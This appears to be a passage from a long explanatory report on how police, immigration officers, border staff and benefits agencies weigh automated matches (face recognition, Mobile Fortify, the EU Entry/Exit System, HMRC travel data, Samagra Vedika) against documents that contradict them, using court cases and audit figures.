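Two other American cases began with desk work, where officers have more time. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face match. The next year he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges. He is suing the detective. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and refused the detective immunity at this stage, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

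In Florida, Robert Dillon is suing over an arrest that followed a face match in Jacksonville Beach. His lawyers allege in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* that police searched a number-plate database and found no trace of his car near the restaurant where the suspect was seen. The suspect was a regular there, whereas Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the town. The lawyers say police left all this out when they applied for the arrest warrant. If so, the judge who could have weighed the two automated systems' conflicting results saw only the face match.

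| | Earliest useful check | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Killinger | Comparing the heights and birth dates on the two licences, at the casino | The officer had both licences and explained the differences away |
| Thompson | Comparing his name and birth date with his brother's, in the street | Officers asked for proof of identity, then for fingerprints under threat of arrest |
| Elser | Looking at the evidence she offered, at the first conversation | The officer refused, and the department looked later |
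| Osorio | Finding out where he was when someone presented the cheque, before the arrest | It came only after he had been in jail |
| Dillon | Searching for his car near the restaurant, before the warrant | Police did it but, his lawyers allege, did not tell the judge |

In all five cases, the police could have made a useful check before anyone went to jail, without any extra equipment. Time pressure explains rather little of what happened. Jager had a man in handcuffs at the end of a night shift, but the detectives in Kentucky and Florida were working from pictures and could have waited a day.

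Later stages did not make up for the missing check, partly because each person could assume somebody else would make it. Jager expected the jail to find out who Killinger was. It did, but the prosecutor, who had Jager's report, still continued the case. In Florida, Dillon had already given police his side, but if his lawyers are right, the judge who issued the warrant never heard it.

The cases differ in how much the evidence could prove. Osorio's absence from the bank was close to conclusive, whoever he looked like. Dillon's missing car was weaker evidence, since he could have travelled another way, but a judge would still have wanted to know about it. Killinger's licence was strong evidence only because the officer's records check had confirmed it, which makes his the clearest case of wrong deference among the five.

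### How often officers override a match

Biometric Update counts Killinger's arrest as at least the twelfth wrongful arrest in the United States caused by misused face recognition. It notes that most of the people arrested were Black, though Killinger is white. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* covers cases up to August 2025. Such lists leave out people whom officers let go.

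The Metropolitan Police comes closest to counting these cases. Its false alert rate works out at roughly ten false alerts among more than three million faces, and the BBC reported that none led to an arrest. By that measure officers corrected every error, but the measure is lenient. Thompson's stop did not lead to an arrest either, and he says it left him distressed and afraid that it would happen again. A better count would separate alerts that officers dismissed on sight, those that ended after a conversation, and those that ended only when someone produced a passport or gave a fingerprint. Only the last group would show how officers treat documents that contradict a match.

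The number-plate audit in Roseville has a similar gap. None of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop, which suggests that officers there reliably notice when the plate on the screen differs from the plate on the car. That conflict is easy to resolve because officers can see both plates at once and don't have to take a stranger's word. The audit provides little evidence about what officers do when the reading is correct but the driver insists that the car is her own.

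Reno's figure of 168 has the opposite fault. It covers only people whom officers cited or took away, so it leaves out anyone who showed a licence and walked free. Even if Killinger obtains all the names and finds, say, ten more mistakes, that would measure the share of enforced matches that were wrong, not how often Reno's officers overrode the casino.

None of these sources counts wrong overrides, in which a wanted person showed a convincing ID card and the officer let him go. A police force could find some by looking for people it arrested soon after an officer dismissed an alert about them. The wrongful arrests show that some officers have deferred far too much, but until someone looks for wrong overrides, it is hard to say whether officers as a group defer too much or too little.

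### The police case, and the rule that a match is only a lead

Police have reasons to trust these tools. Jager told Killinger that his department had used such systems to catch murder suspects, and the city's lawyers described the casino's software as "so reliable" that officers asked for the casino's help in identifying people. In the four London deployments of January 2026, none of the 33 alerts was false, so releasing anyone flagged because they had a plausible card in another name would have been a mistake. People who know that the police want them have good reason to carry such a card.

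This argument is much stronger for some offences than for others. Someone may die if an officer wrongly overrides a match to a murder suspect. Had Jager made the same mistake, he would have released a man who once fell asleep in a casino, and the police would have had a name, a licence number and an address with which to find him again. Accepting the match instead kept an innocent man in custody for a night and most of a day. Even a match that was probably right would have been a poor reason to jail him, so Jager's belief that the software was good was not enough to justify doing so.

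The safeguard police forces cite most often is a rule that a match is only a lead, which may start an investigation but cannot justify an arrest. A template policy from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance includes such a rule and tells agencies to warn anyone who receives a match. Police in Sparks, which borders Reno, promised similar limits for a new face recognition project. Five employees would have access, and messages about a match would carry a disclaimer that it is not a positive identification, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*.

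Killinger's lawyers claim in The Nevada Independent's *Sparks is using facial recognition to fight shoplifting* that Reno still had no policy on face recognition in April 2026. Nevada has no comprehensive law on it either, and a 2025 bill that would have required police departments to write policies never came to a vote. A written rule would probably have helped in Reno, where the officer says he was following custom, but other departments have made wrongful arrests despite having one. Detroit's police promised in 2019 that a match would never be the sole basis for an arrest, yet by August 2023 the city accounted for three of the known wrongful arrests, according to Michigan Public (2023). Osorio's complaint describes a similar rule in Florence.

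Officers can satisfy the lead-only rule too easily, because it requires more evidence but may not specify what kind. Jager told Killinger that a reasonable person would go by "the software" and "the pictures", including the one on Killinger's own licence, and conclude that all of them showed one man. Jager thought he had several pieces of evidence, but they all showed the same resemblance. An officer who thinks this way could obey the rule and still make the arrest.

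Detroit later adopted a narrower rule. According to Keyser-Cooper, police there may no longer show a witness a line-up containing someone whom face recognition picked out, unless other evidence links that person to the crime. This prevents a witness's recognition of a look-alike from being treated as independent confirmation. The rule would not have protected Killinger, because the officer, not a witness, recognised the look-alike.

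## What do border and immigration officers do with contradicting papers?

Police forces at least say that a face match is only a lead. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, has reportedly told members of Congress that a match from its phone app settles a person's immigration status. It reportedly also said that an officer can disregard a birth certificate that contradicts the match.

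### How Mobile Fortify works

An officer using the app, Mobile Fortify, points a phone at someone's face, and the software compares the face with a bank of 200 million images. According to the user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the app returns a name, a date of birth, a nationality, any "alien number" the government has assigned, and whether an immigration judge has decided that the person should be deported. The data come from the State Department, the FBI, state records and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency that developed the app. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the number of face images in the underlying government databases at more than 1.2 billion.

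According to an internal privacy document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the phone first sends the photograph to CBP's face-matching service. If the service finds no match, the officer can scan the person's fingerprints with the phone and search for those instead. Nobody may decline a scan, and the government keeps all photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. By February 2026, ICE had used the app in the field about 100,000 times.

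Fingerprints are much better evidence of identity than a face, but in this sequence officers use them only after the face search has failed. If the face search returns the wrong person, nothing prompts the officer to check fingerprints, the step most likely to reveal the mistake.

Even at the invented venue's strict false match rate of one in 100 million, comparing a face with all 200 million images would produce about two false matches on average. ICE's real error rate may be higher or lower. Some citizens may also have no photograph in the databases, for example because they have never applied for a passport, so any match for them would be false.

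### What ICE reportedly told Congress

In October 2025, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials had described an apparent match by the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told lawmakers that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is an alien. Common Dreams reprints the statement.

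This is a politician's account of what unnamed officials said, and ICE has not published it as a rule. Thompson's "may" also describes a permission, so an officer could still decide to check a birth certificate. 404 Media later put it more strongly, writing that ICE had told lawmakers the app "should be trusted over a birth certificate", which would leave officers no such choice.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and CBP, has not publicly answered Thompson on this point. When 404 Media reported that month on scans in the street, the department said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". It later told The Washington Post that the app operates under "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data use, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. Those limits cover who may see and keep the data, but not what an officer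 should do with a birth certificate.

Under a 2023 DHS directive, however, face recognition used for identification could not be "the sole basis" for enforcement action. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and 24 other organisations quoted the directive in a letter to the DHS privacy office and asked whether it was still in force. WIRED has since reported that DHS removed its department-wide limits on face recognition before approving the app. EPIC also pointed out that CBP and the airport security agency, both part of DHS, check a traveller's federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match. If Thompson's account is right, ICE trusts the app more than CBP, which built it.

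Many people officers scan have no document that could contradict the result. In one Chicago video, a 16-year-old says he is a citizen but has only a school ID, and an officer tells him he can leave if he will "do a facial". The school ID could help show who he was but not where he was born.

### Two wrong names in Oregon

On 30 October 2025, ICE officers in Woodburn, Oregon, arrested a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. One officer photographed her and searched for a match in Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, which returned only a "similar person". The officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", according to the judge's opinion as quoted in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. A second search returned somebody else. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites a CBP official's testimony that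 the app had given two different names, both wrong.

The two scans matched the woman to two different people, so an officer could see there was a problem without any papers. Repeating the scan was a sensible check, and the disagreement was good evidence that at least one result was false. Matching results would have been weaker evidence that the identification was right, because the same software might well pick the same look-alike twice.

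ICE took the woman to a detention centre in Washington State that day and released her a few days later, after she asked a court to intervene. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that an image search could not definitively establish who she was and that only fingerprints would provide certainty. His finding seems to conflict with treating a match as definitive, but he was not deciding whether ICE may use the app. His injunction bars warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first finds probable cause to believe that the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant arrives. The government appealed in April, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* listed the case as ongoing in June.

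The same hearings showed how officers had chosen where to go. They used Elite, an app that maps people with an "immigration nexus". Like IPIC, a British Home Office tool, it helps to select cases. One witness said its leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". During the Woodburn operation, officers saw a man get into a van and ran its number plate. They concluded that the owner was on their target list, then followed the van without confirming who was driving. Any past contact with the immigration authorities could count as an immigration nexus, so even when Elite identified someone correctly, it could lead officers to a person who had come lawfully and later become a citizen.

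### Who someone is, and what status they have

Mobile Fortify displays a name and an immigration status together, but each has a different basis. The name is based on a resemblance between two photographs, while the status is the one recorded for the named person in a database entry that may be years old. An officer who wants to test the result has to know which of the two the scanned person's papers contradict.

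| Claim | How it can be wrong | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The man is Juan Pérez | The software has picked a look-alike | Fingerprints, or a confirmed photo card in another name |
| Juan Pérez has no right to be here | The entry predates his citizenship or his latest permit, or mixes two people's files | A passport, naturalisation certificate or residence card, confirmed with the office that issued it |

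Suppose that nine in ten face matches name the right person and that the status entry is correct for 95% of those people. Both are then right in about 86% of cases. These figures are invented, but the combined result can never be more reliable than the face match alone. A better photograph would help prevent false matches but would not correct a wrong status entry. If the man is Juan Pérez and his record doesn't show that he became a citizen last year, every new scan will return the same outdated status.

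A birth certificate is strong evidence that someone with a certain name was born in Florida, but it has no photograph, so it is poor evidence that the man holding it is that person. Someone facing deportation could borrow one, so ICE has a reasonable case for not treating it as proof on its own. But the certificate gives the officer a name and date of birth to look up. If a passport or driving licence photograph under that name shows the same man, the face match is probably wrong.

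Gehovani Alvirde Ruiz, a construction worker in Alabama, may have experienced an error of the second kind. He is a lawful permanent resident, and he testified that agents detained him in his front yard in February 2025 and told him that his residence card and Social Security card were both fake. Reason's *DHS Official Testifies ICE Agents Can't Trust REAL IDs* reports that, by his account, an agent then came to his cell and asked how much he had paid for the card, saying it was the best forgery the agent had ever seen. After about two hours, the agents released him and said there had been an error in their system.

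If that explanation is right, the flag was wrong and the card was genuine. The agent also misjudged what the card's quality meant. Nearly all genuine cards look perfect and few forgeries do, so its quality was evidence that it was real. But he had already decided that the card was false, so he took its quality as a sign of a skilled forger.

In Cottage Grove, Oregon, a database record again ended an arrest. Agents handcuffed a green-card holder named Juanita and at first could not find her in their system, then said she had a border-crossing warning, according to her daughter in The Chronicle's *Juanita’s story*. While the family was looking for a copy of her card, the agents said they had found her record, took off the handcuffs and left. The card was in her pocket and the agents may never have seen it, so this is weak evidence of how they would have treated it.

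The department is extending the technology to local police, Anderson (2026) reports in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, one version scans a face and displays an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to release them. A local officer looking at a residence card would then have no way to tell whether it contradicts the face match or the status entry.

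### Leo Garcia Venegas's REAL ID

Leo Garcia Venegas, a US citizen born in Florida, builds houses in Alabama. Immigration officers have detained him three times, and each time he had a REAL ID, a driving licence that meets federal standards. DHS itself certifies that states comply with those standards, and Alabama issues its version only to citizens and lawful residents.

An order in *Leonardo Garcia Venegas v. Tom Homan et al* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama, sets out Garcia Venegas's account of his first two encounters with officers. In May 2025 officers raided a building site and forced his brother, who was in the country unlawfully, to the ground. Garcia Venegas began filming, and officers tackled him while he shouted that he was a citizen. They took his licence from his pocket, told him it was fake and held him in a car for over an hour. He kept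 asking them to check his Social Security number. One eventually did, confirmed his citizenship and released him. Three weeks later another officer found him working alone inside a half-built house. Officers told him his licence could be fake and held him for 20 to 30 minutes before accepting that he was a citizen.

At that stage of the case, the judge had to treat these allegations as true. Philip Lavoie, the DHS official who supervised the local office, described the May encounter very differently in a sworn declaration. He found no record of the June encounter.

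The two Garcia Venegas encounters show how officers weighed a card against a database, but they are not cases of deference to a flag, because nobody has reported that a face match or other automated flag led officers to him either time. A licence did not end either encounter, whereas a Social Security check quickly ended the first. That check worked because he was born in the United States. Social Security records might still have listed a naturalised citizen as a noncitizen, as they did some of the voters whom SAVE flagged, and the same check could then have seemed to confirm a groundless suspicion.

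The third detention may have started with a database. ProPublica reports that on 2 May 2026 (Reason says March) agents followed Garcia Venegas home, pulled him from his car and shackled him. The car was registered to his brother. DHS said that ICE had made "a routine vehicle stop on a car registered to an illegal alien", that he was "NOT detained" and that officers released him after establishing who he was. That took about 15 minutes. Garcia Venegas replied in a court filing that they could have seen at once that he was not his brother by looking at the licence in his hand.

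He was clearly right about the licence this time. The registration pointed to the car's owner, and the officers needed to know whether the driver was that man. A photo licence in another name is good evidence that the driver was someone else, whatever it proves about citizenship.

### Does a REAL ID prove citizenship?

The government argues that a REAL ID "can be unreliable to confirm U.S. citizenship", as Lavoie testified at a hearing on 28 May 2026. He cited "numerous arrests" of people who had one and turned out to be in the country illegally. The government's lawyer, Gaillard Ladd, added that a state may issue the card to someone with lawful status who then loses it. Judge Jeffrey Beaverstock asked why airport security accepts the card if immigration officers don't.

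The judge's question has a fairly good answer. Airport staff mainly need to know who a passenger is, while an immigration officer also needs to know whether the person may be in the country, so a card can be reliable for the first purpose but incomplete for the second. Alabama gives the card to lawful residents as well as citizens, so the government is right that it does not prove citizenship.

A REAL ID is still strong evidence of lawful presence, at least when the state issued it. To discount it, the government would need to show how often people who produce a genuine REAL ID turn out to be in the country unlawfully. Lavoie's arrests don't establish that rate, because it also depends on how many cardholders his agents checked. If they checked 1,000 and found that 20 had lost their status, they could truthfully describe numerous arrests even though 98% of the cardholders were lawfully present.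 Lavoie told the court that he was no expert in REAL ID law, and he could not say whether Alabama issues the cards to aliens.

Ladd's argument also doesn't fit what happened to Garcia Venegas. It concerns genuine cards whose holders have since lost their status, but officers reportedly told him his card was fake. An officer can check for a forgery by confirming the card with the state that issued it, and for lost status by searching immigration records under the name on the card, without first handcuffing the holder.

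Beaverstock refused to dismiss the lawsuit in early September, according to *US Citizen and Construction Worker Wins First Round in His Lawsuit* (2026), a statement by the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents Garcia Venegas. On 21 September he blocked three alleged policies in several counties of southern Alabama while the case continues. Reason's *Judge blocks warrantless ICE construction site raids* (2026) reports that officers there may not enter private building sites without a warrant or consent, detain workers without specific suspicion, or keep holding them after they show evidence of citizenship or lawful presence. The order is narrower than the injunction Garcia Venegas had asked for.

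The government said that no such policies exist but that blocking them would hamper enforcement. According to Latchem (2026), in *Trump Judge Shreds DHS Excuse for Arresting U.S. Citizen*, the judge wrote that this "defies reason". The judge also found "no factual support whatsoever" for the officers' belief that Garcia Venegas might be an alien. Neither this case nor the Oregon one required a judge to decide whether a Mobile Fortify match can outweigh a birth certificate.

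The number of citizens who have had similar experiences is disputed. ProPublica counted more than 170 citizens whom immigration agents detained in roughly the first nine months of the administration, many after agents wrongly called their documents false. At a conference in May 2026, a senior ICE official, Matthew Elliston, said that agents had arrested zero citizens because they mistook them for illegal aliens. The figures differ partly because the department does not count shackling a man for 15 minutes as detention. Nobody has published the number of citizens whom agents stopped but released as soon as they showed a card, so neither figure gives an error rate.

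### How Europe's Entry/Exit System counts days

Officers at European borders may accept a traveller's identity but dispute how long she has stayed. British visitors, like many others who need no visa, may spend at most 90 days in any 180-day period in the Schengen area, a group of countries that have abolished routine checks at their shared borders. Officers used to count these days from passport stamps. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which completed its rollout in April 2026, replaces the stamps with an electronic record of each arrival and departure, linked to the traveller's face and fingerprints.

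The count starts when an officer registers the traveller's entry and stops when an officer registers her exit. According to Travelling for Business, a trade site, when departure queues grow long, border officers sometimes suspend the electronic checks, glance at passports and wave people through. The traveller goes home with no stamp or exit record, and the system keeps counting. She gets no warning, so she may first learn of the error at the desk on her next trip.

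Suppose a woman enters Spain on 1 June and flies home to Manchester on 10 June, but nobody records her exit. She returns on 15 September, having used ten days of her allowance. The system counts 107 days, from 1 June through the day she returns, and flags her as 17 days over the 90-day limit.

Even without her papers, an officer could see that this record is incomplete, because she has just got off a plane from Manchester and so can't have been in the Schengen area all summer. The only open question is when she left. A boarding pass for 10 June would be good evidence. A booking confirmation would be weaker, because people change their plans, but a payslip showing shifts worked in Manchester in July would support it. If she has none of these, the officer can't rule out that she overstayed and flew home last week.

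Under the old system she would probably have had an exit stamp to show. The new system has done away with stamps, and travellers are now advised to gather other evidence. In August 2026 the British Foreign Office told people to raise errors with border officials the next time they cross and to have evidence ready. Officers have asked some travellers for six months of travel history. The European Commission suggests complaining to the data protection authority of the country concerned, and it offers an online calculator for checking the count. It is better to find a mistake before reaching the desk, where a traveller may face refusal or a fine. In Spain, fines start at about 500 euros.

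### Sixty-one days at Faro

Michelle O'Gorman, a British woman, was leaving Portugal through Faro airport on 28 March 2026 when border officials told her she had overstayed. She said the stamps in her passport proved she had spent 61 days in the Schengen area, but by her account the officials refused to listen. They classed her as an overstayer and told her she could not return to any Schengen country for 180 days, but gave her no written notice and did not mark her passport. The Spanish Eye retells the story from the Telegraph, whose travel expert Gill Charlton helped her send scans of the passport to the Portuguese authorities. Within hours, officials in Lisbon confirmed that she had stayed 61 days and was free to return.

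The new system seems the likely source of the error, but it was still being introduced that month, and an officer could have miscounted the stamps by hand. Either way, to overstay, she would have had to stay at least 30 days longer than the stamps showed. EU law has a rule on how much weight such stamps carry, but the officials could have resolved this conflict by adding up the dates in the documents she had with her.

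The officers were also under little pressure to decide right away. O'Gorman was leaving the country, so they could have copied her passport, told her they would write once someone had checked the count, and let her board. If she had overstayed, they could have imposed the ban a week later. Instead they announced the ban first, and because they put nothing in writing, she had no formal decision to challenge. She got the ban reversed with a newspaper's help, which most travellers don't have.

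### What the refusal figures cover

Border officers recorded 19,985 refusals of entry through the EES from January to March 2026, according to figures from the EU's IT agency eu-LISA in The Connexion's *What reasons might lead to entry refusal from EES system?*. About 22% of these refusals (4,353) were because the traveller had already reached or exceeded the 90-day limit. Only 190 of all those refused were British.

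Some of the 4,353 refusals involved travellers who had used up their 90 days, and others may have involved a missing exit record, so the total is neither a count of errors nor a full count of overstays. It leaves out anyone who persuaded an officer with a boarding pass and people like O'Gorman, whom officials flagged as she was leaving. The quarter also ended before the system was fully in operation, so the total is of little use for judging the missing exits that travellers reported over the summer.

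Officers most often refused entry because they did not think the traveller had justified the purpose and conditions of the stay (7,202 cases). False passports were among the least common reasons. That is some evidence that officers seldom detect forgeries at these borders, though the figures would not include forgeries that officers missed. Estimating how often the day count is wrong would require the agency to publish how many travellers disputed it, what evidence they offered and how many corrections followed.

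## What do benefits staff do when evidence contradicts a data match?

People who never left home have also had their benefits stopped because of missing travel records. In autumn 2025 HMRC, the British tax authority, stopped paying child benefit to 23,794 claimants because airline data suggested that they had gone abroad and stayed there. About 60% of them turned out to be entitled to the money. HMRC already held payroll records showing that thousands of them still worked in Britain, but it didn't check those records until after it had stopped the payments.

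The officer who arrested Jason Killinger had a licence in front of him that contradicted the system's flag. Most of HMRC's staff had no comparable evidence, because the agency had removed the step at which they would have seen it. This failure differs from deference, and telling staff to be more sceptical of the data would not have prevented it.

### How the travel check worked

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and a claimant who moves abroad usually loses the right to it. Parents don't have to confirm that they still qualify until the child reaches 16, so HMRC can keep paying for years after a claimant leaves. HMRC estimated that it lost £270 million to fraud and error in child benefit in 2024-25, or 2% of spending, and unreported moves abroad are among the most common causes.

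*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find claimants who had left the country. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with the passenger information that airlines submit before departure. If someone seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer, the Home Office returned their name as a match.

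A match based on flight data is fairly weak evidence of where someone lives. Airlines submit passenger information before the journey, so a person who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. HMRC used only flight data, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry had no return journey on record. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and should only be a starting point for enquiries.

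In a pilot from March to December 2024, experienced staff looked people up in the payroll system before contacting them. British wages paid after the supposed departure are strong evidence against the flag, partly because the records come from an employer and are independent of the airline data. Interpreting them takes some judgement, because a company pension can look like a wage and a director may draw a salary from a British firm while living in Spain. The check removed 527 people, about 12% of the matches. They kept their payments, and HMRC never contacted them.

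HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and suspended their payments at once. The practice of suspending payments before asking questions therefore began in the pilot.

### Why HMRC dropped the payroll check

HMRC had planned to run the full programme with experienced staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. In May 2025, a workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff decided that the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry. No senior official was responsible for the programme, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

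HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had moved the check "to streamline the process" (*Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). The change saved HMRC's staff a look-up, but it meant that thousands of working parents had to gather papers to prove something HMRC could have found in its own files.

HMRC had also underestimated its temporary staff. In late October it trained them to do a simplified payroll check, and by mid-November they had cleared 5,327 people. The simplified check was less thorough than the original and tended to favour the claimant, so it may have cleared some people who had left. It was still far better than no check, and HMRC could have used it from the start.

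HMRC told the National Audit Office that a member of staff made each suspension, following guidance, so none of these decisions was automated. But that person had a match, no payroll record and no word yet from the claimant. More care would probably not have changed the decision. Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania have overridden wrong risk scores, but they had other information to check the scores against. Calling the HMRC suspensions automation bias would blame the clerks for a choice that others made in a workshop.

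The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout unintentionally covered five years. The rollout therefore also flagged some parents for absences that ended before their child was born. HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun.

### Proving that a journey never happened

Sharna Vincent, from north-east England, had booked a holiday in Portugal for October 2023 but fell seriously ill and did not go. Two years later HMRC wrote that it was stopping her child benefit because it had information that she had left the country. According to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry*, she rang the helpline and explained that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, but "they weren't interested".

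Her call is the closest this case comes to an official at a counter choosing between a flag and a document. She offered staff evidence that contradicted the flag, and HMRC's own payroll records could have confirmed it in minutes. Hers is the only account of the call, and the person who answered may not have had access to those records or the authority to act on them. Within weeks, HMRC was letting a dedicated phone team restore payments on a claimant's word alone. Instructions therefore seem to have mattered more than any trust staff had in the data.

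The letters asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. People who had flown to most European countries got a longer, 14-page version with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested. HMRC believes most claimants received this version. Some of the evidence was poorly suited to the dispute, since someone who never travelled has no return ticket. The best proof is the airline's record of who boarded, which is hard for a passenger to get.

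Jess Paine, a lecturer from the Isle of Wight, had not checked in for the flight to Mexico that HMRC said she had taken. She couldn't get through to a person at the Home Office, so she sent HMRC her bank statements and medical records. The payroll check would not have helped her because she is self-employed. It also can't help parents who are out of work, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

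The flags were least reliable in Northern Ireland, where many people fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) reports that HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found 82 of them ineligible. That is about 10%, compared with 39% for the whole rollout.

Another HMRC official told the committee that this may not have shown up in the pilot because it probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. But 140 cases should have been enough to reveal it if anyone had counted Northern Ireland separately. About 76 of the matches would have been right at the pilot's overall precision, compared with only 14 at 10% precision.

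### Was the pilot more accurate?

The National Audit Office calculated that HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot as ineligible, compared with 38% in the first rollout. The rollout figure has since risen to 39% as HMRC closed the last cases. HMRC relaunched the programme in March 2026 with the payroll check back in place.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, to 27 July 2026 |
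|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before any contact | Dropped, then restored in a simpler form | Before any contact |
| Payments during the enquiry | Stopped at once | Stopped at once | Continue for at least a month |
| Cases | 4,183 matches | 23,794 matches | Almost 4,100 enquiries, about 650 closed |
| Ineligible, as a share of all matches investigated | 54% | 38% | – |
| Ineligible, leaving out people cleared by payroll records | 61% | 49% | Almost half |

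Dropping the payroll check cannot explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom the check cleared, whenever it took place. The longer period of travel data probably explains part of the fall, since someone who went abroad four years ago has had more time to come back. The fall alone does not show that careful staff made the flags more accurate.

HMRC also began accepting confirmation of eligibility by phone, which the pilot did not allow, and it attributes the difference mainly to this change. If some of those callers had moved abroad, HMRC overrode correct flags, and the true share of ineligible claimants was higher than 38%. Marks told MPs that this was a "very high-trust model". Nobody has checked a sample of the calls, so the size of this error is unknown.

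"Confirmed ineligible" also overstates what HMRC established, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. By the end of December it had found only about 1,000 people ineligible. Marks told the committee in January that the 5,600 enquiries he still counted as open concerned people who had not replied and who HMRC assumed had left. Most of the 9,600 people counted as ineligible by the end of February had therefore probably never replied.

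A parent still in Britain who loses the money has every reason to reply, so months of silence are fairly good evidence that someone has left the country. The evidence is weaker if the letter went to an old address or the parent gave up on the 14-page form. The total fell by about 300 between March and July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider.

Even the number of eligible people changed. In January Marks gave the committee a figure of 17,048, but in his September letter he gave the final number as about 14,400. The earlier figure may have counted everyone whose payments had restarted, which is how the Public Accounts Committee's inquiry web page, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, describes it. If so, HMRC later decided that some of those people were ineligible.

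### What it cost to suspend first

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, about half of the £128 million it had expected that year. That is a large saving from flags that were wrong more often than right. It is a good reason to use travel data, but a much weaker reason to stop payments before checking with claimants.

An average-sized family receives roughly £40 a week at current rates. If HMRC had kept paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month while it waited for replies, it would have spent about £1.6 million, less than 3% of the savings, and could have tried to recover the money. Most of the 14,400 entitled families could then have answered the letter without losing any income.

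HMRC defended immediate suspension by citing the pilot, in which 61% of enquiries ended with a finding of ineligibility. At that rate, suspending first makes sense only if stopping an entitled family's money is at most about one and a half times as bad as paying an ineligible family for a little longer. In the rollout the rate was 39%, so suspending first made sense only if stopping an entitled family's money was the less harmful mistake. While the payments were still suspended, HMRC told The Detail that it was "confident that the majority of suspensions are accurate".

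The payroll check alone would not have solved this. The 5,327 people it eventually cleared were a little over a third of those wrongly suspended. It might also have cleared some people HMRC had already reinstated by then, but thousands of entitled people would still have lost their payments. The National Audit Office's summary gives a figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants whose payments stopped without warning, which seems to exclude those the payroll check cleared.

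HMRC fixed the process within two to four weeks of noticing the problem. It stopped opening new enquiries, gave people four more weeks to reply, apologised and backdated the payments. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but could not say how long families had waited on average for their money. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. This low total, which HMRC mentions as a sign of how claimants fared, is poor evidence of that because people had to complain and show a loss to get anything.

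Under the second rollout, claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and then another month before it decides. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four and can send them online. HMRC now also uses ferry and rail records and leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic.

There is little sign yet that the flags left after the payroll check have become more precise. Marks presents the second rollout's result, almost half ineligible, as an improvement on 39%, but the 39% includes people whom payroll records cleared at the start, and the new figure leaves them out. Without them, about half were ineligible each time. The new result may still change, and could well rise, because HMRC had closed only about 650 cases by July and cases where people never reply take longest to close. The clearer gain is that wrongly flagged people now keep their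 money while they answer.

The government had forecast savings of £350 million over five years, but HMRC now expects to save less. To make up some of the difference, it is considering searching a longer period of travel data again, this time with a safeguard against flagging absences that ended before the claim began.

### Samagra Vedika and the power to disagree

Officials in Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, had an explicit right to disagree with their system. Since 2016 the state has used software called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare, including the ration cards that entitle poor families to cheap food. A family cannot have a card if, for example, it owns a car or earns more than a set amount.

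The software must work out which records in up to 30 government databases belong to the same person, although the databases share no common ID number and clerks spell names differently. Amnesty International explains that such software first discards pairs of records that clearly differ. It then scores the remaining pairs on details such as name, address and date of birth, and groups the records it classifies as matches. If it wrongly links a poor man to a car owner with a similar name, the poor man appears to own a car.

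Officials in Telangana, India, still had to visit applicants and check their papers. But they also had to consult the system before deciding, and had to give reasons and evidence if they went against it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). Following the system was therefore less work, a design flaw that made deference more likely.

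Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad, lost her family's card in 2016. She applied for a new one, waited more than four years, and learned in 2021 that officials had refused on the grounds that her husband owned a car. The software had wrongly matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller who was dying of cancer, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Bee says no official ever came to the house.

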